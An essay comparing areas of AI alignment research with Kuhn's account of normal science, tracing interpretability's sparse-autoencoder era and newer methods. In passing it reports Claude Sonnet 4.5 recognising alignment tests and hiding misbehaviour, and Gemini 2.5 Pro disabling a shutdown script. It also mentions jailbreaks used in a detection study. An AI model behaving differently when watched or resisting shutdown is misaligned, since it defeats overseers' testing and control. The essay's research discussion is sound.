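# Why interpretability looks more like normal science than other alignment research

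## What normal science is, and the four kinds of alignment research compared

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want, including systems more capable than any that exist today. The field has several fairly separate areas. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability ("interpretability" for short) explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the parts inside it. Others study the mathematics of agents, look for ways to supervise systems whose work no human can fully check, or test what AI systems do.

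Alignment researchers often call their field "pre-paradigmatic" and describe interpretability as the part closest to normal science. Both ideas come from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he used "normal science" to mean research in which a community takes its basic concepts and methods for granted and uses them to solve problems.

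### How a science develops, according to Kuhn

In Kuhn's account, a science begins without agreement. Several schools study roughly the same phenomena, each with its own theory and favourite experiments, and every author has to argue for the foundations again. A field at this stage is pre-paradigmatic. A paradigm is the set of concepts, exemplary results, methods and standards that a research community shares. Each early school may have something much like a paradigm, but the field as a whole does not.

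Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely, and a sympathetic reader counted about twenty-two senses of it in his book. In the second edition he therefore distinguished the whole set of shared commitments from one part of that set, the exemplar. An exemplar is a concrete solved problem that later researchers imitate.

His best-known illustration is electricity. In the first half of the eighteenth century, nearly every important experimenter had a separate theory of it. Some thought attraction was the basic effect and explained repulsion as a mechanical rebound. Others treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. Neither group could explain much about conduction. A third group started from conduction and held that electricity was a fluid that ran through conductors. The disagreement even affected which observations people recorded. Chaff that flies towards a rubbed glass rod bounces off it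 again, but hardly any early description of electricity mentions this, because the bounce looked mechanical.

Several supporters of the fluid theory tried to bottle the fluid, which led in the 1740s to the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin explained how the jar worked, and his success did more than any other argument to win over the field, even though his theory never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Afterwards electricians could stop debating first principles and build special equipment for narrow questions. When they later disagreed over whether there was one electrical fluid or two, both sides soon concluded that no experiment could settle it and kept building on Franklin's work.

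Agreement came, then, because one school solved a problem that its rivals also cared about. Normal science follows such agreement, and Kuhn compared it to solving puzzles. People solving a crossword assume that it has an answer, and if they fail, they blame themselves rather than the crossword. Most eighteenth-century astronomers treated the Moon's motion this way. For decades nobody could derive the observed motion from Newton's laws, and a few astronomers proposed changing the law of gravity at short distances. The rest kept the law, and in 1750 one of them worked out how to apply it successfully.

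The Moon's motion was for a time an anomaly, a result that the current paradigm should explain but does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*, scientists ignore most anomalies or explain them away. The ones that threaten the paradigm disrupt daily practice, for instance by casting doubt on a widely used instrument. If enough of these accumulate, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis.

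Chemistry went through one in the 1770s. Chemists then believed that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston, yet they kept finding metals that gained weight when roasted. Some suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. By the time Antoine Lavoisier began his experiments on gases, Kuhn writes, there were almost as many versions of the theory as chemists working on the subject, and the field had started to look pre-paradigmatic again. Lavoisier's oxygen theory replaced phlogiston as the paradigm. A new paradigm has to keep most of the old one's solutions, though it usually loses some.

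### Six features to look for

The six features below summarize Kuhn's book for the purpose of comparing areas of research. Kuhn never drew up such a list himself, and someone else might well have come up with more or fewer.

1. An agreed object and vocabulary. Researchers agree on what they are studying and mean the same things by their main terms. Electricians who could not agree whether the bouncing chaff was an electrical effect lacked this.
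2. Exemplars. Newcomers learn from the same solved problems, as physics students all meet the inclined plane and the pendulum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways of attacking them, and also supplies the standard for judging a solution. Christiaan Huygens worked out the swing of a solid pendulum by treating it as a collection of Galileo's idealised ones, and Daniel Bernoulli then worked out the flow of water from a tank by treating the water like Huygens's pendulum.
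3. Shared methods and tools. Members of the field use the same kinds of instrument and agree on how to use them.
4. Puzzles expected to have answers. Kuhn gives a cure for cancer and a lasting peace as problems that are often not puzzles, because they may have no solution. He compares them to a jigsaw with pieces from two different boxes.
5. Agreed standards for judging a result. Suppose someone builds an instrument to measure the wavelength of light. It is not enough that it attaches a number to each spectral line. The builder must show from optical theory that the numbers are wavelengths, or colleagues may decide that the instrument has measured nothing.
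6. Errors that other groups find and correct. This is the feature for which the book offers the least direct support. Kuhn does say that a solution has to satisfy the profession and not just its author, and that precise expectations make it easier to notice when something has gone wrong. Many readers have nonetheless taken normal science to be dogmatic. Schindler, in *Normal Science*, argues that Kuhn's text does not support that reading, and that normal scientists have good grounds for their commitment to a paradigm and deal with anomalies pragmatically.

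A field can have some of these features and lack others. Kuhn called his division between the periods before and after a paradigm much too schematic. He also thought that a community with its own shared commitments might have fewer than twenty-five people, so researchers in one area of alignment could be doing normal science while the rest are not.

### Why researchers call alignment pre-paradigmatic

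Complexity theory is the mathematical study of how much time and memory a computer needs to solve different problems. A trained reader can place a new paper in the field without knowing who wrote it. The paper might give a faster algorithm, prove that no algorithm can beat a certain speed, or show that a problem is among the hardest in its class. Each type of result has a known place in the project of sorting problems into classes by difficulty. With a new piece of alignment research, the reader's best clue is often the name of the author or laboratory. From it the reader can infer the school of thought, its assumptions, and what it counts as progress.

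*Pre-paradigmatic*, a short definition from Dovetail, a group that works on the mathematics of agents, similarly says in general terms that alignment has no accepted set of concepts, theories and methods. It also says that researchers do agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems for which they want a paradigm. For that reason, Dovetail describes many of its own research problems as searches for a definition.

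The electricians could settle many arguments with a jar and a glass rod, but alignment researchers are divided over AI systems that nobody has built yet, and over how much today's systems can reveal about them. An optimist expects a method that works on current models to carry over to much stronger ones, while a pessimist holds that success now is almost no evidence of success later. Two researchers at opposite ends of this range can accept every number in the same experiment and still disagree on whether it counts as progress.

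### Four kinds of alignment research

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what goals, agency and reasoning are in any agent. A typical question is how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove. Ordinary probability theory helps little here because it assigns every provable statement a probability of 1 from the start. A typical result is a criterion for reasoning well in this situation and a proof that some algorithm meets it. The best-known criterion is roughly that no betting strategy a computer can run efficiently will make unlimited profits at limited risk by betting against the agent's stated odds.

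Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. For example, researchers might have two AI models read a long story and argue for opposite answers to a question about it. They then test whether a judge who has not read the story can answer correctly, and compare how often the judge is right after a debate, after hearing a single adviser, and with no help. Current models stand in for future ones, and the judge's ignorance of the story stands in for the gap in ability that researchers expect between supervisors and future models.

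Evaluations test what AI systems can do and tend to do. For example, an evaluation might test how large a software task a model can finish without help, or whether it will deceive a user if deception would help it complete an assignment. The result is usually a rate, such as the share of test runs in which a particular model succeeded or misbehaved under particular conditions. An evaluation does not have to explain the behaviour it measures.

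Interpretability researchers try to give such an explanation. A typical question is how a language model continues a phrase that appeared earlier in the same text. In the mechanism they found, one part of the network attaches to each word a record of the word before it. A later part uses these records to find what followed the current word last time, and raises the probability of that continuation. Researchers dispute whether such results amount to a paradigm yet, but the results are about a definite object that can be described with a small vocabulary.

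### What is inside a network

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, units that each compute one number. For example, a layer of two neurons might receive three inputs that indicate whether a text is in French, whether it names a city and whether it contains computer code. Each input is 1 for yes or 0 for no. The table gives the weights, the numbers that the network learned in training.

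| Input | Weight to neuron 1 | Weight to neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| City | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Activations are the numbers a network computes from an input using its weights. Here each neuron multiplies every input by the matching weight and adds up the products. A French text with no city and no code produces the activations (1, 0). A French text that names a city produces (1 − 0.5, 0 + 0.87), or (0.5, 0.87).

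A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the activations. "French" is the direction (1, 0), "city" is (−0.5, 0.87) and "code" is (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows from one point, the three directions are evenly spaced around a circle. The layer stores three features in two neurons, an arrangement called superposition. This saves neurons, but no neuron represents a single property, and neuron 1 reacts to all three. If a text is French, names a city and contains code, the arrows cancel out and the activations are (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of these properties. Superposition therefore works well only when the overlapping features rarely occur together.

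Suppose the next layer has a neuron with weights of 0.5 and 0.87. It subtracts 0.5 from its total and replaces any negative result with zero. For a French text that names a city, the total is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, or about 1, so the neuron's activation is about 0.5. For a French text that doesn't name a city, or a text in another language that does, the activation is zero to within rounding. Together, the two layers detect French texts that name a city. A circuit is a connected set of parts, like this one, that carries out one computation.

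Real networks don't come with the labels in the table's left-hand column. A researcher has the weights and activations, and has to discover which directions mean something. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few candidate features from a large dictionary. It learns to reproduce many recorded activations while using as few dictionary entries as it can for each. If it worked perfectly on the example, it would turn (0.5, 0.87) into one unit of the first arrow, one unit of the second and none of the third. A person or another model would still have to look at the texts where each arrow appears and work out that the first one means "French".

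### Doubts about using Kuhn here

Some alignment researchers think the whole comparison is overrated. Kuhn based his theory on case studies from the physical sciences, which he admitted choosing partly because he knew those sciences best. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he meant his pattern to describe the natural sciences and did not see it in sociology or philosophy. It may not apply widely even within the natural sciences. A reader quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Kuhn* (2019), a blog's selection of responses to a review of Kuhn's book, objects that Kuhn reused a handful of unusual examples, and that molecular biology works too differently from fundamental physics for one theory to cover both. If trained networks turn out to be messy in the way cells are, physics is a poor guide to what a mature science of them would look like. Kuhn's theory would have better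 support if a study defined "paradigm" and "normal science" precisely enough to measure them, and then found his pattern in the decades since he wrote.

These are good reasons not to treat his cycle as a law, or to assume that alignment must pass through its stages in order. They are weaker reasons to reject the six features, because we can check whether two laboratories use the same methods or correct each other's mistakes without believing anything about scientific revolutions.

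Another objection is that alignment aims to build something as well as to discover things. Kuhn wrote that scientists can choose problems that look solvable with the tools at hand, whereas engineers often have to take on whatever urgently needs solving. Critics of the comparison therefore prefer the Apollo programme as a model, since alignment researchers, like rocket engineers, mostly agree about the goal and are confused about the means. They accept that Kuhn's account fits interpretability better than the rest of the field, because there are now trained models to study. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) says that the view of AI safety as a branch of safety engineering is increasingly popular, but finds it in tension with a simpler view that the field includes any project that aims to reduce harm from AI. On either view, a shared purpose unites the field, even without a paradigm.

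Alignment researchers probably don't fully agree about their goal. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that alignment is about robust and reasonable compliance rather than love of humanity, which would not need arguing if the goal were settled. Alignment has open questions about its goal as well as scientific ones, and Kuhn's features apply mainly to the scientific ones.

Resembling normal science also does not make a kind of research more useful. Kuhn warned that a paradigm can cut a community off from socially important problems that cannot be reduced to puzzles its tools can handle. Normal science seems to move so fast partly because its practitioners pick questions they can expect to answer. An area of alignment with all six features could contribute little to safety, and the most important question could lie in an area with none of them. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* calls interpretability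 neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment. A more hopeful essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, says interpretability could be part of the foundation of a future science of artificial minds, but it also expects that the fastest route to more powerful systems will continue to reveal little about how they work.

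## How far interpretability has become normal science

Several of the people who built interpretability have said that it has no paradigm. In *Zoom In*, an essay that gave the field much of its vocabulary, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) wrote that Kuhn's description of pre-paradigmatic fields fitted theirs uncomfortably well. Researchers disagreed about what to study, how to study it and how to judge the results. Those trained in deep learning tended to want a benchmark for interpretability methods, and some from human-computer interaction wanted user studies.

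Olah and colleagues suggested studying a network as a biologist studies an organism, by making claims about it that an experiment could refute. Such claims are hard to make about a whole network, so they began with small circuits, often of fewer than a dozen features. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen if its weights change.

The main example in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" is a family of neurons in an image classifier that respond to curves at different angles. When the researchers generated images to excite one of these neurons as much as possible, the images contained curves. When they rotated a picture of a curve, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle started. They also worked out the mechanism from the weights, set new weights by hand to match their explanation, and obtained neurons that behaved much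 like the originals. A wrong explanation would probably have failed that last test. The researchers acknowledge that a claim about a few neurons is much smaller than a claim about what the model will do.

In 2024 Olah still thought that even the most basic abstractions, including features, were open to debate, as he and Jermyn wrote in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They criticised papers that define a metric and measure it carefully but never show that it tracks the property of interest. Kuhn's instrument-maker likewise has to show that the numbers really are wavelengths. Olah and Jermyn admitted to a lapse of their own, when a change to how they trained sparse autoencoders looked promising in the summary statistics until they examined the features it produced. For the time being, they preferred to trust patterns too intricate to be noise or an artefact of the instrument, like the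 cells in the first drawings made with a microscope. That is a reasonable way to recognise a discovery, but it can't show which of two explanations of the same pattern is right.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at particular answers. They gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and called interpretability "a pre-paradigmatic field still in search of the right abstractions".

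A researcher who scored the field's candidate paradigms in 2024 also found them inadequate. The tests, adapted from Kuhn, were how well the evidence supports a candidate, how widely it applies and how much new work it makes possible. A mathematical account of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, earned 4.5, 5 and 5 out of 5. It breaks the network's computation into many nearly linear pieces. It is rigorous but leaves the researcher with products of very large matrices and no account of what they mean. The superposition hypothesis earned 3, 4 and 5. It predicts neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and researchers do find them, but other explanations predict them too. The idea that networks represent features as directions got only 2 for generality and 2 for new work. Researchers mostly invoke it after finding a direction, and when they fail to find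 one, they can't tell whether the idea is wrong or the data were poor.

### Sharkey's case for an inherited paradigm

Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that the field has always had a paradigm, which it inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism. Computational neuroscientists model how brains process information, and connectionists try to explain thought with networks of simple units.

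On one view, interpretability researchers got from neuroscience the idea that networks represent things at all, as well as the ideas that a representation can extend over many neurons, that several can overlap by simple addition, and that abstract ones build on less abstract ones. The two fields also use similar methods. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel worked out what neurons in the visual cortex do by finding the stimuli that excite them, and interpretability researchers collect the inputs that most strongly activate an artificial neuron. Neuroscientists burn or cool brain tissue to learn its function, and interpretability researchers use ablation, removing or neutralising one part of a network to see what changes. Interpretability has also adopted neuroscience's standards for a publishable result. Neuroscientists reported a human neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability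 researchers later reported an artificial one for Donald Trump.

Sharkey sees two smaller paradigms, which he calls waves, within this one. From about 2012 to 2021, researchers mostly studied individual neurons. Many people in machine learning doubted that networks contained any understandable structure, so simply documenting some was a contribution. But many neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues studied one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Superposition could explain this, and in 2022 a study of it in very small networks started the second wave, in which researchers looked for directions in the activations. Sparse autoencoders became the standard way to find them. Sharkey thought that by 2025 this wave had also entered a crisis.

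If he is right about the inheritance, interpretability may look like normal science mainly because it started out with another discipline's concepts and methods. Competing explanations rely on features of the networks themselves, such as how easily researchers can record and alter them. Researchers certainly did some borrowing. Olah and colleagues took several of their tests for curve detectors from visual neuroscience, judged their evidence by that field's standards, and thanked neuroscientists for sharing hard-won lessons about weak methods.

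Resemblance to neuroscience is weaker evidence that interpretability inherited a paradigm from it. One reader with a background in neuroscience replied to Sharkey that researchers in almost every science learn what a part does by turning it up or down, and that many of the shared concepts date from a time when neuroscience and AI were hardly separate. The history of polysemantic neurons may also count against Sharkey's view. By his own account, neuroscientists had observed such cells since perhaps 1998 and had sparse dictionary methods by 1996, yet interpretability researchers puzzled over the same problem for years before adopting the same solution. He calls this a curious deviation from the paradigm, but it could equally suggest that they had inherited little of it.

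The ideas that interpretability inherited from computational neuroscience probably account for much of its vocabulary and early experiments, but for little of its speed. Sharkey says that computational neuroscience has progressed slowly because computational science is so hard to do on brains. If the same ideas led to faster progress in artificial networks, the ideas can't be the reason for the difference.

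Adam Shai, another researcher who replied, agreed that brains are hard to study but suspected the deeper problem is that nobody has the right framework. As weak evidence, he pointed to how far the neuroscientific approach has got in the few years that researchers have had an intelligent system they can easily experiment on. He also asked whether calling the field pre-paradigmatic makes any practical difference. People who do so may only mean that it has no good paradigm. Sharkey doubted that the label mattered much. Someone else wanted to keep a separate word for fields whose existing paradigms don't address the questions that matter, because that affects how to do research in them. Another critic asked why Sharkey's history left out the older literature on explainable machine learning, which had already discussed many of the same failures.

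Sharkey concedes that the answer depends on where one places the field. He says interpretability could well count as pre-paradigmatic if it is seen as part of machine learning, because its practitioners have had to fight for recognition there and are still establishing an agreed set of facts, concepts and practices. This is a significant concession, because in Kuhn's account paradigms belong to communities, and most interpretability researchers train and publish among machine-learning researchers. Ideas with a long history in neuroscience are a paradigm for them only if they use those ideas to settle arguments.

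### The rise and retreat of sparse autoencoders

For about two years, much of the field worked on improving sparse autoencoders, which makes this work a good test of Sharkey's account. Polysemantic neurons, which have several meanings, make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, there are 25 possible connections to tell apart. Researchers hoped to use a sparse autoencoder to replace such neurons with a dictionary of features that each have one meaning.

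Early versions of the autoencoder limited the number of active entries with a penalty proportional to their size, which caused an error called shrinkage. Suppose the true amount of the feature "French" in a text is 1, and the autoencoder assigns it the amount *a*. Training minimises the squared error plus the penalty, (1 − *a*)² + λ*a*, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The minimum is at *a* = 1 − λ/2, so when λ = 0.2 the autoencoder assigns 0.9 instead of 1.

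One remedy was to penalise the number of active entries and ignore their size, but this created a new puzzle. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, noticed that such a penalty controls only how often entries are active on average. A few entries could be active on more than a tenth of all tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) as long as others were rarely active. These very active entries often had no clear meaning. The team added a penalty term that grows with the square of an entry's frequency, which removed most of the very active entries and reduced accuracy slightly.

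Other faults were harder to repair. In a larger dictionary, a broad entry such as "city" tends to split into narrower ones for different sorts of city, which is called feature splitting. Absorption is worse for anyone who relies on the labels. If the dictionary also has an entry for Paris, the "city" entry may stay inactive on texts about Paris, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active entry than for two. The "city" entry then has an exception that is missing from its label. Sharkey takes both faults as a sign that sparsity is the wrong thing to optimise. His list of anomalies also includes features that need more than one direction, unexplained geometric relations between features, and the lack of a satisfactory definition of "feature".

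Up to this point the work looks much like Kuhn's puzzle-solving. Researchers shared an instrument, knew its faults and compared their fixes by a common measure, the accuracy of the reconstruction at a given level of sparsity. In March 2025 Smith and colleagues published a test of whether the instrument was useful for anything beyond reconstruction.

They tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. They trained their detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with new jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, for instance because they asked the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters. One detector was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a single direction in the model's activations from labelled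 examples. The others could use only a few entries of a sparse autoencoder. The team expected these to do better on the unfamiliar examples, since a classifier built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

The classifiers built from dictionary entries did worse than the linear probe, which scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples, on a scale where 1 means every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. A classifier with one dictionary entry failed to fit even the training data. With about 20 entries it fitted the training data and did well on similar examples, but its performance dropped clearly on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder's reconstructions had also lost some of the relevant information, and a linear probe trained on them scored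 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar examples than one trained on the original activations.

The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in the data. One entry that separated harmful from harmless prompts very well was responding to question marks, which only the harmless set contained. The team corrected the data before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. They also came to doubt that even a perfect autoencoder should have beaten the probe, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether sparse autoencoders find the features that a network really uses, but better evidence about whether they had been worth the field's effort, especially since other studies found similar results.

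In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) thought at first that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were good at spotting accidental correlations and poor-quality data, but then they got similar results with simple methods. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they say they were repeatedly misled by promising results, and that the advantage vanished once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

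*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, contains a more direct test. The researchers built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew the correct answer independently of the method under test. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Interpretability researchers had spent years improving scores like the 71% figure, and Olah and Jermyn's complaint about metrics applies to those scores.

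### The pragmatic turn

Smith and colleagues announced with their results that they would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 30 November 2025, their team also gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. It now wants each project to be tested on a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a safety problem with future ones.

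*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk by the team's leader the next day, illustrated the idea with a case from Anthropic. Anthropic's alignment tests had found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, largely because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers then subtracted a direction associated with being in a test (a steering vector) from the model's activations, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it.

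The team regretted spending much of 2024 on the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, since nobody knew what a given amount of remaining error meant in practice. It now recommends trying simple methods first, including ones that do not look inside the model. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time. The team says this broader programme is not mechanistic interpretability, and thinks the name is unimportant.

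Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic does similar work, but follows its curiosity for longer and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. The Google DeepMind team does not rule out that ambitious reverse-engineering will succeed, but would judge it by the same tasks. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

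### The methods of 2026

No single method has replaced the sparse autoencoder. One group of researchers has turned to activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers record activations from the target model, insert them at reserved positions in the oracle's prompt and add a question in ordinary language. They train the oracle on questions with known answers, such as which words came before or after the text that produced the activations.

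Within months, other researchers were working on the oracles' faults. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list invented details and vague answers among these faults. They made four changes to the training, which left the oracles only marginally more capable but much easier to use, and released a common set of tests. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested how far the answers can be trusted by having four oracles try to recover a secret word that had been trained into a model but never appeared in its output. The oracles were most accurate, and their confidence most informative, when the researchers could list the possible words beforehand and have the oracle score each one, which an auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't do. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not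 to Read* (2026), a concept can also be present in the activations without the oracle mentioning it.

A natural language autoencoder does not need questions with known answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that researchers developed the method because sparse autoencoders, though very informative, produce outputs that still need interpretation. In the version described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one language model turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match. The score is one minus the ratio of the squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect.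 The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

That score does not require the text to be true, and some of it is false. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the description may name a king the passage never mentions. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words, and check them by other means. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they used the method to investigate why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in other languages.

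They also revisited a case that Lindsey and colleagues had studied in an older model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", its features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line. The new method suggested that Opus 4.6 also planned to use "rabbit". The researchers then changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", and steered the model with the resulting difference in activations. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

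*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, another Anthropic paper from 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, a refinement of an older technique called the logit lens. The logit lens takes activations from an earlier layer and applies the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for possible next words. This works only if both layers encode information in the same way, so the Jacobian lens first applies a correction to the earlier layer's activations. To compute the correction for each layer, researchers calculate how a small change in its activations would alter the final layer at the same position and later ones, then average the results over a thousand prompts. The lens then produces a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads code with a bug in it, the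 list can show that the model has detected the bug.

The method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, found the main claims convincing and the lens useful but limited. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, other researchers compared the J-lens with the logit lens on two small models from 2019. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers of the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger. Anthropic worked with far more capable models, so both results may be correct. If they are, the J-lens's correction does not help in every transformer.

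Parameter decomposition looks for a network's mechanisms in its weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) repeats the argument that this is the natural place to look, because training writes the mechanisms there. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix of a small language model into simple pieces that must add up to the original matrix. As few pieces as possible should matter on any one input, and removing any combination of the others should leave the output almost unchanged. While the pieces are being trained, an algorithm searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

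This last requirement discourages feature splitting. Suppose the method replaced one mechanism with ten near-copies and marked only one as necessary for each input. The search could leave several of the other nine switched on, and together they would spoil the output. Consistent with this, when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold in their experiment, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In two methods related to sparse autoencoders, it grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

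That is the best evidence so far that a new approach can remove one of Sharkey's anomalies, although Sharkey is one of the paper's main authors. The model has only four layers and 67 million parameters, and the decomposition is fragile. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the output differed from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and after 160 steps it differed by 25. Sharkey and his co-authors do not think complete robustness would be desirable, but nobody has settled how much is enough.

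### A crisis, or no paradigm to begin with

Sharkey interprets the trouble with sparse autoencoders as a Kuhnian crisis, and the symptoms fit. Researchers came to doubt a widely used tool, voiced their discontent, and went back to arguing about what a feature is. But a crisis requires a paradigm, and a popular tool may have held together a field that had none. Kuhn thought that scientists keep a paradigm until they have another to replace it. The Google DeepMind team, with no new theory to adopt, switched to whatever simple method worked and changed its standard for judging results at the same time, which looks more like engineers changing tools than scientists changing paradigms.

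However, the methods that beat sparse autoencoders share their most basic assumption. A linear probe looks for a direction in the activations, and a steering vector is such a direction. Neither would work well unless the network represented the property in question at least roughly as a direction, and a score of 0.999 is good evidence that this network did. The hope that failed was the more specific one that activations break down into a dictionary of features with one meaning each, and that enforcing sparsity will find them. Researchers still assume that networks represent properties in their activations, and still test their claims by intervening on the network. Even those who decompose weights, and regard mechanisms as more basic than features, use ablation to determine which mechanisms matter.

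Sharkey is therefore right that a paradigm formed around sparse autoencoders and went into crisis, but that paradigm was smaller than his title suggests. It sat within a looser set of assumptions that most interpretability researchers still hold. These assumptions help researchers design experiments but don't establish which results count as progress, and a paradigm in Kuhn's sense would do both. The field's record on the six features of normal science is uneven in 2026.

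1. An agreed object and vocabulary: partly. Everyone studies the weights and activations of trained networks, and rival groups can check a claim against the same numbers. The main term is unsettled. Olah and colleagues treat a feature as a direction in the activations, while Sharkey would define it as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism.
2. Exemplars: yes. The curve detectors showed newcomers what a complete explanation of a circuit looks like. Researchers also try new methods on old cases, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the rhyming couplet. Others have used parameter decomposition to recover the mechanism for continuing a repeated phrase in a small model trained for that purpose.
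3. Shared methods and tools: mostly. Ablation, probes and steering are common property, and much of the software is too. There has been no standard way to divide a network into parts since confidence in sparse autoencoders fell.
4. Puzzles expected to have answers: yes for narrow questions. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, drew up a joint list of puzzles with authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. The largest puzzle is a complete account of a network in terms of its true concepts, and Smith and colleagues are unsure that such concepts exist. It may be one of Kuhn's jigsaws with pieces from two boxes.
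5. Agreed standards for judging a result: no. A researcher can appeal to correct predictions about a small circuit, to a strikingly intricate pattern, to accurate reconstruction or to success on a proxy task. These can conflict, and the Google DeepMind team and Lindsey's group disagree about how early in a project the last of them should apply. On this feature the field is furthest from normal science.
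6. Errors that other groups find and correct: yes, within a small circle. People who had worked on sparse autoencoders and wanted them to succeed published some of the most damaging results. The circle is small enough that Rajamanoharan and Nanda are authors of both negative studies from 2025, which makes the two less independent than they look. The GPT-2 test of the Jacobian lens is a better sign, because it came from outside the laboratory that invented the method.

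## An object that exists and can be recorded in full

Interpretability researchers study trained networks, which already exist, and they can record every number a network computes. These advantages are separate, since human brains also exist but nobody can record one completely.

According to the argument from existence, alignment researchers spent years trying to understand capable artificial agents before any existed. They could reason about what such an agent would want or how it would plan, but no experiment could prove them wrong. Then machine learning produced networks that could recognise objects, and later ones that could write and solve problems. This gave researchers real systems whose internals they could examine.

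The dates fit this argument. Sharkey's first wave of interpretability began in about 2012, when deep networks became good at recognising images, and researchers turned to language models as those improved. But funding, computing power and the number of people in machine learning grew over the same years, so the dates are only weak evidence for it.

Interpretability researchers study models that already exist. This helps explain why interpretability differs from agent foundations, which is about agents in general, including ones nobody has built. It can't explain a difference from evaluations or scalable oversight, because researchers in those areas also experiment on existing models. If something about the models sets interpretability apart from those areas, it is more likely to be how much of a model researchers can see.

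### Olah's comparison with brains

Chris Olah wrote in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that he was struck by how much easier his job was than a neuroscientist's. A neuroscientist can record only some of a brain's neurons, has limited control over which ones, and can test only so many stimuli. Olah could record every neuron in an image classifier as it processed millions of images, with no noise or fatigue effects. If he forgot to record something, he could run the same image through the network again and get the same numbers, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines.

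He also had the weights, which give the strength of each connection and whether it excites or inhibits. Neuroscientists put enormous effort into mapping which neurons connect to which, and even a finished map would lack this information.

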